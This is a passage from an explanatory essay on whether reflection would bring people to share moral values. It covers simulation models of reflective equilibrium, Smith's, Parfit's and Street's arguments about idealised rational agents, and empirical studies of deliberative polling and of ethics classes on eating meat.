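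The reason for the narrowing seems to be systematicity. Few theories imply a great deal from one or two principles, so agents who insist on such theories have fewer places to go. The results for other weights support this explanation:

| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | Pairs with the same end state | Pairs with compatible end states | Typical number of end states |
|---|---|---|---|
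| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 57% | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 31% | 22 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 23% | 55 |

But agents who share a preference for simplicity could come to agree even if the moral truth were complicated. If it really is permissible for the bystander to divert the trolley, then the agent who adopted sentence 4 gave up a true belief for a simpler theory, and other agents with the same preference would have made the same mistake.

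The percentages are also not estimates for real debates. Freivogel notes that one detailed application of reflective equilibrium, to the precautionary principle, involves well over a hundred elements. A topic of that size would leave much more room for ties, and he doubts that people would reach a unique result. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024), Freivogel and Cacean later tested four versions of the model over a wide range of settings. The model's behaviour depended so much on the weights and the number of sentences that they drew no general conclusion about how well any version performs.

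### Taking one case at a time

Agents in these simulations compare every possible theory before choosing one, which nobody can do in practice. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models people who consider cases one by one, as philosophers do when somebody thinks of a new counterexample.

In the model, a case is a string of answers to yes/no questions. A rule consists of a centre case and a tolerance, which is how far another case may differ from the centre and still fall under the rule. The agent has intuitions about whether to accept or reject some of the cases. If an intuition conflicts with her rule, she can ignore the intuition, move the centre, change the tolerance, or postpone the case.

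For example, suppose Jane and Eric want a rule about when it is all right to lie. They ask four questions about each lie: Would the truth hurt? Is the subject trivial? Does the liar gain nothing? Did the listener ask? Both start with YYYN (yes to the first three, no to the last) as the centre, such as an unprompted compliment on an ugly hat. They accept any lie that differs from the centre in at most one answer.

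A woman then asks a friend whether he liked her holiday photographs, and she would not mind if he said no. This case is NYYY. Jane and Eric both feel that a polite lie would be fine, but the case differs from their centre in two answers, so their rule forbids the lie. Each decides to move the centre by one answer, Jane to NYYN and Eric to YYYY. Both new rules permit the lie about the photographs and still permit the compliment on the hat.

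Next, a dying patient asks her doctor about her chances. This case is YNYY, because the truth would hurt and the subject is not trivial. Neither Jane nor Eric has an intuition about it, so they apply their rules. The case differs from Eric's centre in one answer and from Jane's in three, so Eric approves of a comforting lie and Jane does not. They had the same rule, the same intuitions and the same cases in the same order, and neither made a mistake. This is path dependence, and it gets worse as they go on, because an agent in this model may not reclassify a case. Every later change to Jane's rule has to preserve her verdict on the doctor.

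Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten agents. When the agents started with different rules, they reached nearly ten different equilibria on average. With five questions per case, the model has 128 nontrivial rules, and ten agents choosing among them at random would also hold between nine and ten different rules on average. By this measure, the agents agreed hardly more after reflection than they would have by chance.

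Agents who all started with the same rule did better, but they still drifted apart, and more so when more of the cases came with intuitions. The program usually assigned the intuitions at random, so they did not point towards any particular rule, and each one added a possible conflict that two agents could resolve differently. Basing the intuitions on a feature required of every acceptable case improved agreement only when no more than about a tenth of the cases came with intuitions.

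Groups came close to full agreement when the agents had the same starting rule, habits for resolving conflicts, ranking of which features matter most, proportion of intuitions and order of cases. Even then, agreement was not certain. Agents who usually changed their tolerance agreed more often than agents who usually moved the centre, because they had fewer options. But some of these agents tightened their tolerance until they accepted no cases at all.

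### Why the two studies draw different lessons

Freivogel regards his results as good news for reflective equilibrium, while Baumgaertner and Lassiter conclude that philosophers have underestimated how hard it is to reach a shared equilibrium. They differ partly because they measured agreement differently. Both studies found that most agents do not come to hold exactly the same view, but Freivogel also counts compatible and similar outlooks as agreement.

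The agents in the two models also started from different positions. Most of the random pairs contradicted each other at first, so they had little agreement to lose, whereas a group that starts with a single rule can only keep its agreement or lose it. This difference cannot explain why agents with different starting rules did so badly, but another might. Every rule in the case-by-case model consists of a centre and a tolerance, so no rule is simpler than another. The model has no equivalent of systematicity, which does most to bring agents together in the other model.

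Baumgaertner and Lassiter warn against judging one model better than the other, since they represent different ways of reflecting. Their model is closer to how people think in one respect, because people meet cases one at a time. But Rawls allowed people to revise any judgment, whereas their model bans reopening cases. The ban ensures that each agent reaches an equilibrium, but it also makes early accidents permanent. Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that their simplifications favour the method, so real people would not converge more easily than their agents. This seems doubtful for agreement between people, because if Jane could reconsider the dying patient after thinking about other cases, she might come to agree with Eric again.

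Neither study supports the claim that faultless reflection leads everyone to one view. Freivogel accepts this and recommends pluralism, on which several different outlooks can be equally justified. A realist can agree, but must also accept that if two people in full equilibrium contradict each other, at least one of them has a false belief that the method did not correct. The score Z measures how well an agent's beliefs fit together and how close they are to where she began, not whether they are true, so a clansman who believes in avenging insults could score 1.

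### Other people and the world

The agents in both studies reflect alone and never learn what anyone else concluded, so they cannot follow Scanlon's advice to look for the point where they diverged. Freivogel suggests that people who discover they have reached very different equilibria should doubt that they have finished reflecting, and reconsider.

Later work has added some interaction between agents. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), introducing a collection of papers on reflective equilibrium, describe a second model by Baumgaertner and Lassiter, in which agents announce their verdicts to their neighbours. An agent whose rule and intuition conflict can use a neighbour's verdict to break the tie. Groups with more connections were more likely to settle on one rule. This is encouraging, but the agents' intuitions all came from a single rule that the model treated as correct. If the early verdicts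 had been mistaken, announcing them might have spread the mistake. The agents also imitated each other without exchanging reasons, so the model does not show what argument can achieve.

According to Brun and colleagues, Tersman instead argues that someone who finds that an equally capable person rejects one of her judgments should stop using it as a starting point. Jane and Eric would both set aside their opinions about meat and start from judgments they share, such as that kicking a dog for fun is wrong. They would then be less likely to reach radically different views. But Tersman admits that with fewer judgments to constrain them, they would also be more likely to face several equally good options. Experiments can test whether people's views actually move closer when they discuss such questions.

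Richard Lohse, also in the 2025 collection, simulated citizens with different moral and religious doctrines to see when they would accept the same principles of justice, as Rawls hoped they would. His agents reason in small steps and, unlike those in some other recent models, do not interact. Brun and colleagues report that agreement became more likely when more of the doctrines implied the shared principles. This supports what Rawls suspected, but it also means that much of the agreement was already implicit in the doctrines before the agents began to reflect.

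The agents in these simulations never encounter anything like the fishing families' complaints or the results of emancipation. The arguments in Freivogel's model never change, and the new cases in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's are hypothetical. Yet factual discoveries can upset an equilibrium. Manuel Cordes, another contributor to the collection, gives the example of double jeopardy, the principle that courts may not retry someone for a crime after an acquittal. Britain gave up its strict version of the principle after DNA testing made it possible to show, sometimes many years later, that an acquitted person was guilty. This new fact created a contradiction in people's views that had not been there before.

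In Beisbart and colleagues' model, a discovery like this would be a new argument from the principle to a verdict that many people reject. Everyone who held the principle would face the same problem at the same time, which might bring them together. But it might also divide them, because one person could give up the principle while another kept it and accepted that some guilty people would go free.

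## Whether fully informed and rational people would share values

The agents in those simulations made their views fit together, but they could not discover new facts or imagine what someone else's life was like. Philosophers have often hoped that knowledge and imagination would bring people closer to agreement than consistency can. They ask what people would want if they knew everything relevant, pictured it vividly and reasoned without mistakes.

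### From Firth's observer to Brandt's therapy

In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act wrong is, roughly, to say that an ideal observer would disapprove of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts and can picture them as vividly as if they were present. He has no stake in the outcome, feels no special attachment to anyone involved, and is consistent. In other respects he is a normal person. Firth left moral facts out of the observer's knowledge because it would be circular to define wrongness by the reactions of someone who already knew what was wrong.

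Nothing on Firth's list guarantees that two ideal observers would react alike. The requirement that they be otherwise normal makes agreement more likely, since normal people share many feelings. But then the agreement would come partly from human nature rather than from knowledge. An equally well-informed observer from a more solitary species might not care that someone had abandoned a friend.

Richard Brandt gave a similar definition in 1959. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he turned to each person's own desires. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly thinks about all the relevant information. For example, a woman who grew up poor may hoard money long after she has enough. If she often pictured what another $10,000 would and would not do for her, her desire for it might fade. Railton's example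 of Lonnie-Plus, who knows that Lonnie needs clear fluids, uses a similar idea. Brandt did not claim that everyone who completed the therapy would end up with the same desires.

### Smith's argument that rational people would converge

Michael Smith did claim this, in *The Moral Problem* (1994). His problem, as Hubin, in *Converging on values*, explains it, was to reconcile the belief that moral claims are objective with the belief that they motivate people, given that motivation depends on desires. If Jane's desires differ from Eric's, it is hard to see how one objective fact could move them both. Smith's solution distinguishes the desires that actually move people from those they would have if they were fully rational. His argument runs roughly as follows:

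1. Jane has a *normative reason* to do something, a reason that would justify doing it, if a fully rational version of her would want her to do it.
2. To be fully rational, she must have no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, imagine her options properly, and have desires that form a coherent and unified set. No particular desire is required.
3. A desire that someone merely happens to have is arbitrary and cannot justify anything. So there are normative reasons only if all fully rational people would want the same thing in the same circumstances.
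4. Moral claims are about normative reasons that apply to everyone. So they can be true only if fully rational people would converge.
5. Moral argument tends to produce agreement, and the best explanation is that people are discovering moral truths that are not obvious.
6. We can therefore be fairly confident that fully rational people would converge and that there are moral truths.

"All fully rational people" here means every possible rational being. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) imagines that everyone alive wants only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible. They would agree, but if they had happened to want something else, the moral facts would have been different. Smith thinks this would be a form of relativism, so agreement among actual people isn't enough.

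Smith's claim allows for differences in taste. He prefers beer to wine, but he can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to go to a good local wine bar. He treats the preference as part of the circumstances, so a beer drinker and a wine drinker can agree about what to do in each other's position.

Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, thinks this answer works for drinks but not for ideals. He borrows the distinction between tastes and ideals from Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but would be willing to eat it if he came to like it. Gibbard also opposes cruelty, and he wants not to be cruel even if he came to enjoy it. For Smith to be right, rational people would have to agree about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and they would have to share the same ideals, including personal ones that have little to do with morality. Some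 people want to dress fashionably even if they stop caring about fashion, while others regard it as a matter of taste. It is hard to see which fact or reasoning would settle their disagreement.

Sobel also rejects the third premise. He prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, and thinks this gives him a reason to choose chocolate whether or not all rational beings would agree about anything. If Smith were right and rational desires did not converge, nobody would have a reason even to avoid pain. The premise would be more plausible if Smith limited it to moral reasons. But calling other desires "arbitrary" does not show that they cannot justify a choice, since Smith's opponents think that such desires do create reasons.

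### Whether past agreement came from good reasoning

The fifth premise is a historical claim. Smith says that moral argument helped to end old disagreements about slavery, workers' rights and women's rights, and that many remaining disputes persist because somebody is reasoning badly. Sobel doubts that the history supports him. Many arguments that produced agreement contained factual and logical errors, addressed people who were in no position to object, or succeeded because the speaker was persuasive for other reasons. Others succeeded among people who already shared a moral education and words such as "cruel". These arguments may have helped people notice that they already agreed, rather than creating agreement between people who began with very different views.

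Hassan develops this objection by describing *arational* causes of agreement, which do not depend on good reasons. Some operate during an argument. In one study he cites, young Chinese men were more likely to accept an unfair offer if an attractive woman made it. In a 1936 experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, people in a dark room estimated how far a spot of light moved, although it was still and its movement was an illusion. Their estimates differed at first but drew closer when they had to announce them to a group.

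Values can also converge without anyone being persuaded by argument. Non-Muslims in early Islamic states could escape a special tax by converting, and the converts' descendants grew up with the rulers' norms. Danish nobles in the tenth century had political and commercial reasons to become Christians. Sometimes people just need to agree on something, as a football team needs shirts of one colour but can play equally well in red or blue.

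Realists reply that such causes might explain single cases but not a broad trend. Opinion turned against slavery, torture and the exclusion of women from politics in many places, and it would be a strange coincidence if a different accident caused each change. Hassan answers that a single arational cause could produce a trend. One of his examples is Nietzsche's theory that the weak invented the value of equality out of resentment, to protect themselves from the strong. If equality spread because it protected most people, it might keep spreading to new areas without anyone discovering that it was correct.

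Hassan thinks the mere possibility of such an explanation defeats the realist's inference. But as with Harman's cloud chamber, a rival explanation has to be about as good as the realist's, not merely possible. Shaun Nichols, whom Hassan quotes, complains that there are too many stories about the origins of morality and too little historical evidence to choose between them. Still, Smith needs more than a trend. Sobel says he needs examples of radically different cultures that came to agree through facts and sound reasoning. Smith did not supply them, and even these would only be evidence about human beings, not about every possible rational being.

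### Parfit's one mountain

Smith agreed with Derek Parfit's 1984 view that secular ethics is too young for anyone to tell whether it will bring agreement. Sobel points out that this weakens Smith's historical argument. If much past agreement rested on religious authority, that agreement is little evidence of what people would conclude without such authority.

Parfit later became more hopeful. In *On What Matters* (2011), he predicted that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the relevant non-moral facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He differed from Smith about why. Smith thought facts about what people have reason to do *consist in* what fully rational people would want. Parfit thought these facts don't depend on what such people would want, and that people in the conditions he described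 would recognise them. As Farnam Street's *Does Anything Matter* explains, he thought anyone can see that a person has a reason to avoid future agony, whether or not she now cares about it, much as anyone can see that 1 + 1 = 2.

An obvious objection is that Immanuel Kant and Jeremy Bentham disagreed about what people ought to do, though neither was ignorant or confused. Derek Parfit spent much of *On What Matters* arguing that the best versions of Kant's ethics, consequentialism and Scanlon's contractualism support the same principles. Contractualism judges acts by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Parfit compared the defenders of the three theories to climbers going up different sides of one mountain. Some Kantians replied that the theory he had fitted to consequentialism was no longer Kant's.

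Parfit also thought that people often seem to disagree because they expect too precise an answer. He says he goes further than most philosophers in holding that truths about relative value are often indeterminate or imprecise (Parfit 2017). For example, Jane may think curing one person's blindness matters more than curing forty people's migraines, and Eric may think the opposite. If these benefits are only roughly comparable, Jane and Eric are both wrong to insist on a ranking, and both could come to see this. But imprecision can explain only disputes over close comparisons. People also disagree about whether it is ever right to punish an innocent person to prevent a riot, and neither side thinks the answer is close.

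### What would be wrong with Caligula

Street's ideally coherent Caligula, an example she borrowed from Gibbard, is a harder case. He wants above all to maximise suffering. Brandt's therapy would not change this, because Caligula already pictures his victims' pain vividly and enjoys it. Further information would only help him torture more effectively. Street calls such people "ideally coherent eccentrics" and thinks they make no mistake.

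Many readers feel that Street's hypothetical Caligula must be making a mistake. Street could say that they are thinking of the historical Caligula, who was probably mistaken by his own standards, since he also wanted to be safe and admired, and his own guards murdered him. It may also sound wrong to say that anyone "ought" to torture people, but one commenter in a discussion at exapologist (2013) notes that Street asks readers to put such linguistic intuitions aside. She claims that the hypothetical Caligula has missed nothing, and people can accept this while hating what he does and locking him up.

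If Smith is right, Caligula's reasoning must be flawed. In 1994 Smith addressed a milder case, Gilbert Harman's "successful criminal", who sees no reason not to rob strangers. Smith replied that the criminal was intellectually arrogant, because he stuck to his own opinion about his reasons when others had thought about the question and disagreed. But a criminal could listen carefully to everyone, consider each argument fairly and remain unpersuaded. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* finds Smith's reply inadequate, because his theory requires unanimity and a single clear-headed dissenter would refute it.

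On Parfit's theory, Caligula's mistake is that he cannot see that another person's agony gives him a reason to prevent it, even though he has his facts and logic right. He is like someone who understands what numbers are but denies that 1 + 1 = 2. To support the idea that desires themselves can be irrational, Parfit described a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Most people find this irrational even though he knows exactly what will happen.

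Street defends the man. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to her, discusses a version in which his indifference disappears at midnight on Monday, and on Tuesday he bitterly regrets having scheduled an operation without anaesthetic. Street observes that his earlier self is then effectively at war with his Tuesday self, plotting to make sure that it suffers. His trouble is then a conflict within his own life, which a Humean can also recognise. If he remains indifferent all through Tuesday, it is less clear why what he feels should count as agony. Neither version helps much with Caligula, whose preferences are stable and whose victims are other people.

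Caligula threatens Smith's view more directly than Parfit's. Smith needs every possible rational being to converge, so even a merely possible rational Caligula would be a counterexample. Parfit predicted that real people would converge in better conditions, and real people like Caligula are rare. But Parfit still has to explain why ordinary people perceive reasons correctly and Caligula does not. If Caligula says that ordinary people are the ones who misperceive reasons, Parfit can only reply that the badness of agony is self-evident. Street separately argues from evolution that people should not expect their sense of what is self-evident to match independent moral truths.

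### Smith's second answer

By 2024 Smith agreed that his earlier argument had failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names recall Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each studies the other's premises and rejects them on what he considers good grounds. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. To say which of them is the ideal reasoner, Smith must say whose premises were credible in the first place. He can't choose the premises that lead to the desires ideal reasoners share, because that would assume the convergence he was trying to prove. He admits that his charge of arrogance had the same flaw.

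Smith's new argument begins with the idea of an agent, which has desires and acts on beliefs about how to satisfy them. Some kinds of thing have their own standard of success. A parasite lives off a host, so a good parasite feeds well at the host's expense, whatever anyone thinks of parasites. Smith thinks that agents can also be better or worse of their kind, and that the best do what they have most reason to do *robustly*, meaning that they would still do it if things had gone somewhat differently. For example, someone who can pinch himself hard enough to overcome a temptation is a more robust agent than someone who can only hope he won't be tempted.

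Apart from temptation, an agent faces the threat that his future self will want something else and undo his work, or that other people will get in his way. A Humean ideal agent avoids these problems only if his desires happen to fit with theirs, or if he can dominate them or is too far away to meet them. Smith argues that a truly ideal agent would have two strong desires: that everyone be able to learn about the world and satisfy their desires, and that he not interfere with anyone who is doing so, unless that person is interfering with others. He would also live among other ideal agents. If any of them lost these desires for a moment, they would recognise this as a fault and use their self-control to leave him alone.

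On this account, Caligula is a defective agent even though he is coherent and well informed, because he lacks both desires. Smith thinks the argument also favours Scanlon's view over Singer's, because it supports duties to help and not to interfere, rather than only a duty to produce the best total outcome. In 1994 he thought his theory was neutral between such views.

The argument gives each agent a good reason to hope that other people will not interfere with him, but it is less clear that he has a reason not to interfere with them. Caligula's plans are safer if his subjects show restraint, but his own restraint would defeat those plans. Smith can answer that Caligula's success is fragile, because slightly weaker guards or slightly braver subjects would make him fail. But this is a criticism of relying on guards, and a powerful enough Caligula could make the risk very small. He might also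 accept that he is a poor example of an agent and not care, just as he might not care about being a good emperor.

### Whether one mind could compare every life

Apart from the Caligula example, a fully informed person may be impossible. Sobel mentions that in the 1990s several philosophers, including himself and Connie Rosati, found serious conceptual problems with the idea. They were mainly concerned with theories of what is good for a person, but Smith's theory uses a very similar ideal.

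A shepherd who has never left his valley is deciding whether to move to a city. To advise him well, his ideal self needs to know what it is like to live each life. But the shepherd's life may be peaceful partly because he doesn't know what he is missing. If his ideal self lives in the city first, his memories of the theatres will keep him from experiencing the valley as the shepherd does. If he lives in the valley first, the city may seem more exciting to him than it would to someone born there.

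Perhaps he could forget each life before starting the next, and recover all his memories at the end. He would then have to compare hundreds of lives at once, some of which made sense only to someone who did not know about the others. Rosati added that whoever compares the lives must have some personality, which will affect how he remembers them. A restless person will remember the valley as dull, while a patient one will remember it as calm. The shepherd's own personality may prevent him from appreciating some of the lives, but if he compares them with a different personality, it is unclear why the resulting preferences should have authority over the shepherd.

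This objection is strongest when two lives differ in many ways and neither is obviously better. It is weaker for torture, because people can know what a burn feels like without having lived every possible life. It therefore gives us more reason to doubt that informed people would agree about how to live than to doubt that they would agree about cruelty. But many moral decisions also require comparing whole lives, such as the choice between the shepherds' valley and a reservoir for the city.

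### Which idealised self has authority

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is sympathetic to the view that a person should value whatever an idealised version of himself would value, but he argues that what this version would value depends on which idealising procedure one chooses. He imagines meeting a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This enlarged self wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light that are probably not conscious, and says he cannot explain why to anyone with a human brain. Carlsmith could create this world or one full of happy puppies, and his enlarged self tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. The enlarged self may have understood something wonderful, or the enlargement may have given him alien tastes.

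Smaller cases raise the same question. Suppose a novel contains no false statements or bad arguments, but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who learns this must decide whether her ideal self has read it. If her ideal self has, she is an egoist who thinks the book opened her eyes; otherwise she may still be an altruist who thinks it is a kind of brainwashing. "Full information" seems to require reading the book, but the altruist may reasonably hesitate to assume that her ideal self has done so.

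A realist can say, in principle, that the right procedure is whichever one leads to the truth. David Enoch, who is a realist, compares this to making sure that a watch has a charged battery. People have a reason to do so because the time does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, they would have no such reason. Similarly, if a person's attitudes create value, it is not obvious why she should prefer her improved attitudes to her present ones. A defender of the view that they do can reply that information at least keeps people from wanting one thing because they mistake it for another, as when someone reaches for a glass of petrol, thinking that it is gin. This is a good reason to correct mistakes about means and ingredients, but it does not settle whether the altruist should read the novel.

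Someone choosing a procedure for improving her attitudes might pick the one she now trusts most. But that choice relies on the attitudes she hoped to improve, and they may not clearly favor one procedure. She might ask which procedure her ideal self would choose, but she needs a procedure to identify that self. Carlsmith concludes that people can still make mistakes about how to achieve what they already value, and can decide how much authority to give to various imagined versions of themselves, but that at some point they have to decide what to care about without further guidance.

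Jane and Eric might agree after one idealising procedure and disagree after another, which complicates any claim that idealised people would converge. A procedure with enough persuasive novels in it could make almost anyone agree. Agreement would support a shared moral view only if there were some reason, independent of the result, to prefer the procedure that produced it.

### Moral uncertainty without moral facts

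People who doubt that there are independent moral facts still say things like "I'm not sure whether eating fish is wrong". Lukas Gloor, an anti-realist, proposes that they are uncertain about their own idealised values, the values they would hold if they were perfectly wise and informed. If Jane is unsure whether eating fish is wrong, she is unsure what she would conclude after a process of reflection that she now considers suitable. She can therefore be mistaken about eating fish, and new evidence or arguments can correct her, even if no moral truth holds for everyone.

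Gloor divides such a process into an environment and a strategy. The environment might include unlimited time, expert advice and the chance to try different experiences. The strategy is how Jane uses them. She might be *open-minded*, and follow the arguments with few fixed commitments, or *conservative*, and protect some convictions from the start. Gloor does not think either strategy is best for everyone. A person may miss a good argument if she protects her convictions too early, but if she never forms any, she may not reach an answer, because each new question requires another judgment she refuses to make.

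The proposal works best if Jane would reach the same answer each time she went through the process. If her answer would depend on the order in which she read the arguments, her idealised values do not settle the question. Gloor calls such values *under-defined*. More reflection might show Jane that her values are under-defined but would not make them definite, and she would have to form a conviction or accept that she has no settled view.

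Gloor also uses mountains to describe moral theories, but he expects several where Parfit saw one. He compares them to athletic fitness. A marathon runner and a sprinter can both be extremely fit, and neither has to think the other misunderstands fitness. Similarly, two people who want to help others impartially might settle on different accounts of what that means, for example about whether it is good to create additional happy people. If Jane has settled on one of these accounts and is confident that there is no single truth, Eric's disagreement need not make her doubt it. If she thinks there may be a single truth, his disagreement is some evidence that she has missed it. If she has not settled on any account, she has little to lose by reflecting further, since she might discover that what seemed to be separate theories are parts of the same one.

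## Experiments on people reflecting about moral questions

Before Jane decides how much longer to reflect, she might want to know what reflection usually does to people. Researchers have measured what changed when they gave people a briefing and a weekend to reflect, or an article and an hour of discussion, though no experiment can provide full information and unlimited time.

### A weekend in Dallas

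An ordinary poll records people's opinions on questions most of them have hardly considered. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample, bring its members together to discuss the issues, and then survey them again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a large American example, "America in One Room". In September 2019, 526 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas, while a comparison group of 844 answered the same questions without taking part. The participants read arguments for and against 47 policy proposals, discussed them in moderated groups of about thirteen, and questioned experts who disagreed with each other. Nobody asked them to reach a consensus, and they gave their final answers privately.

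There was reason to expect the discussions to polarize people, because partisans tend to look for flaws in the other side's arguments and accept their own side's uncritically, and like-minded groups often become more extreme because they hear mostly one side. The groups in Dallas, however, were mixed, and the briefings covered both sides.

Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On these, most Democrats and most Republicans took opposite sides, and at least 15% of each party chose the most extreme answer (0 or 10 on a scale of support). After the weekend, the two parties' averages were closer on 22 of the 26. On 19, the change was statistically significant or the parties had ended up on the same side. The comparison group hardly changed. Participants' warmth towards the other party also rose by 13 or 14 points on a 100-point scale.

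"Closer" does not mean that the parties met in the middle, as these average levels of support show:

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Keep protecting immigrants who came illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Send aid to reduce poverty and violence in Central America | 7.45 → 7.19 | 3.77 → 4.73 | 3.68 → 2.46 |
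| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.08 → 7.94 | 3.49 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

Both parties turned against the bonds, and the gap narrowed because Democrats' support started higher and fell more. Both became more sympathetic to the young immigrants, and the gap narrowed because Republicans moved more. On at least seven of the 26 proposals, both parties moved significantly in the same direction. There was no proposal on which both moved significantly towards each other.

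This pattern supports convergence more, in some ways, than compromise would have. People might compromise out of politeness, but if they move the same way from different starting points, they are probably responding to something they all heard, which could have been a good argument. For example, Democrats worried about what some of their own party's proposals would cost, and many participants had relatives or acquaintances who were in the country illegally. But the briefing could have had the same effect if it leaned slightly to one side, although advisers with opposing views had checked it.

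Most of the movement did not last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined the answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but was back up to 4.01 ten months later. On the economy, they moved to the right, from 4.26 to 4.79, and then back to 4.34. Relative to the comparison group, the long-term effect on policy views seems to have disappeared, and the warmer feelings faded too.

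Voting intentions are harder to interpret. A year after the weekend, 59.5% of participants and 44.6% of the comparison group intended to vote for Joe Biden. But before the weekend, the participants were somewhat more liberal and better educated than the comparison group, and fewer were Republicans. A statistical model that adjusted for such differences still underestimated Biden's support among participants with moderate views, so the weekend may have had some effect, though probably a smaller one than the raw figures suggest.

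Fishkin and colleagues think it does not matter that the changes in opinion faded if the purpose is to find out what the public would think after considering an issue. They point out that people went home to their usual friends and news and to a bitter election campaign. The surveys fit the explanation that the campaign could have eroded people's better judgment, but they also fit the explanation that the weekend's opinions could have depended on the people they were with, and that they returned to their own views after leaving.

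### Teaching students about meat

Policy questions mix facts with values, and a survey does not measure whether people act on their answers. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer studied a more purely moral argument and looked at conduct as well as opinion. Cokelet and Singer expected students who studied the ethics of meat to buy less of it, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, partly because his earlier research had found that ethics professors behave no better than other professors.

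One experiment included 1,143 students in four courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half read an article by James Rachels arguing that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They then discussed it for fifty minutes and could watch a short film about farming. The other students did the same with an article about giving to charity. About a week later, 43% of the students who had read about meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others.

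Campus restaurants supplied receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals than snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. The drop lasted at least several weeks. Hardly anyone became vegetarian, and the change seems to have come from many students eating a little less meat.

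All the teaching assistants who led the discussions of meat were vegetarians, so the students might have been copying them. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), the same philosophers repeated the study with assistants who had a variety of diets. Half of the 730 students saw the film, which made no detectable difference to opinion. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%. Receipts for 113 of these students showed that meat purchases fell from 51% to 42%, while purchases by 226 students outside the courses did not change.

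The pandemic prevented a longer follow-up. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Jalil and colleagues (2020), who taught economics students about meat's effects on the climate and on health. Meat purchases fell from about 58% to 54%, then gradually rose again over the year. But in records of more than 100,000 meals after a lesson about meat and the climate, meat purchases fell by 5.6 percentage points and showed no sign of rising again over three years, so such effects do not always fade.

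These are good results for a lesson of less than an hour, but they do not show that the argument itself changed what students ate. In the first study, students' opinions about meat were only weakly related to their purchases (a correlation of −0.13). Agreement with Rachels ranged from 27% to 59% depending on who led the discussion. A side test that gave students $10 restaurant vouchers found no difference between the groups. Schwitzgebel and colleagues think that argument, emotion and social influence could all have contributed. The charity article may have backfired, because students who read it were less inclined than the others to give up luxuries.

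Other attempts to change what people eat have had mixed results. In three randomised trials, Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021, *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat*) found that a twenty-minute film could greatly change what people intended to eat without changing what they ate. *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, which summarises a review of the most rigorous trials, concludes that no message or method has been well validated for reducing consumption of animal products. Jan (2025), evaluating that review, criticises its handling of missing data and its exclusion of small studies, so this conclusion may change.

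The lessons at Riverside also changed students' opinions without bringing them much closer together. In the second study, students rated their agreement from −3 to +3. Their average answer rose from −0.15 to +0.48, but the standard deviation, a measure of spread, only fell from 1.66 to 1.61. Most students had not agreed with Rachels before the lessons, and afterwards the class was split almost evenly. The philosophers had chosen a topic on which most of their colleagues who write about it lean the same way, and had assigned an article on only one side. The study was therefore a fair test of whether teaching changes conduct, but not of whether people who hear the best arguments on both sides come to agree.

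### Whether training makes judgments steadier

If careful reflection corrects errors, people who reflect for a living should be less easily swayed by irrelevant details. One such detail is the order in which someone considers two cases, such as diverting a trolley onto one person and pushing a man in front of it. Another is how an outcome is described. If a disease threatens 600 people, a treatment that will save 200 sounds better than one that will leave 400 dead, although the results are the same.

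In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested professional philosophers and other academics on moral cases. The order and wording of the cases substantially affected the philosophers' judgments, and the philosophers were no less susceptible than the other academics. Making people wait and encouraging them to consider different versions and descriptions of a case did not reduce these effects. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, later studies have confirmed that order affects philosophers' judgments, even among those who report expertise in ethics or already know the cases.

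Simulated agents can reach different equilibria because of the order in which they consider cases. In these experiments, order also affected experts' starting judgments, but this does not show that it would affect ideal judgments. A philosopher who learned that she had answered differently because of the wording would probably consider this a mistake and reconsider her answer. The experiment gave people only a short pause, while philosophers may argue over the same pair of cases for years. Still, the findings weaken the suggestion that training is enough to remove distortions, and they make it riskier to treat experts' intuitions as fixed points that everyone else should adjust to.

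Philosophers' settled opinions are also some evidence of where long reflection leads. In 2020, Bourget and Chalmers asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world about 100 philosophical questions, and they present the results in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). Carini, in *Most Philosophers Believe in Objective Morality*, reports that 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. Among atheists, 59% were realists, so religious belief does not explain the majority.

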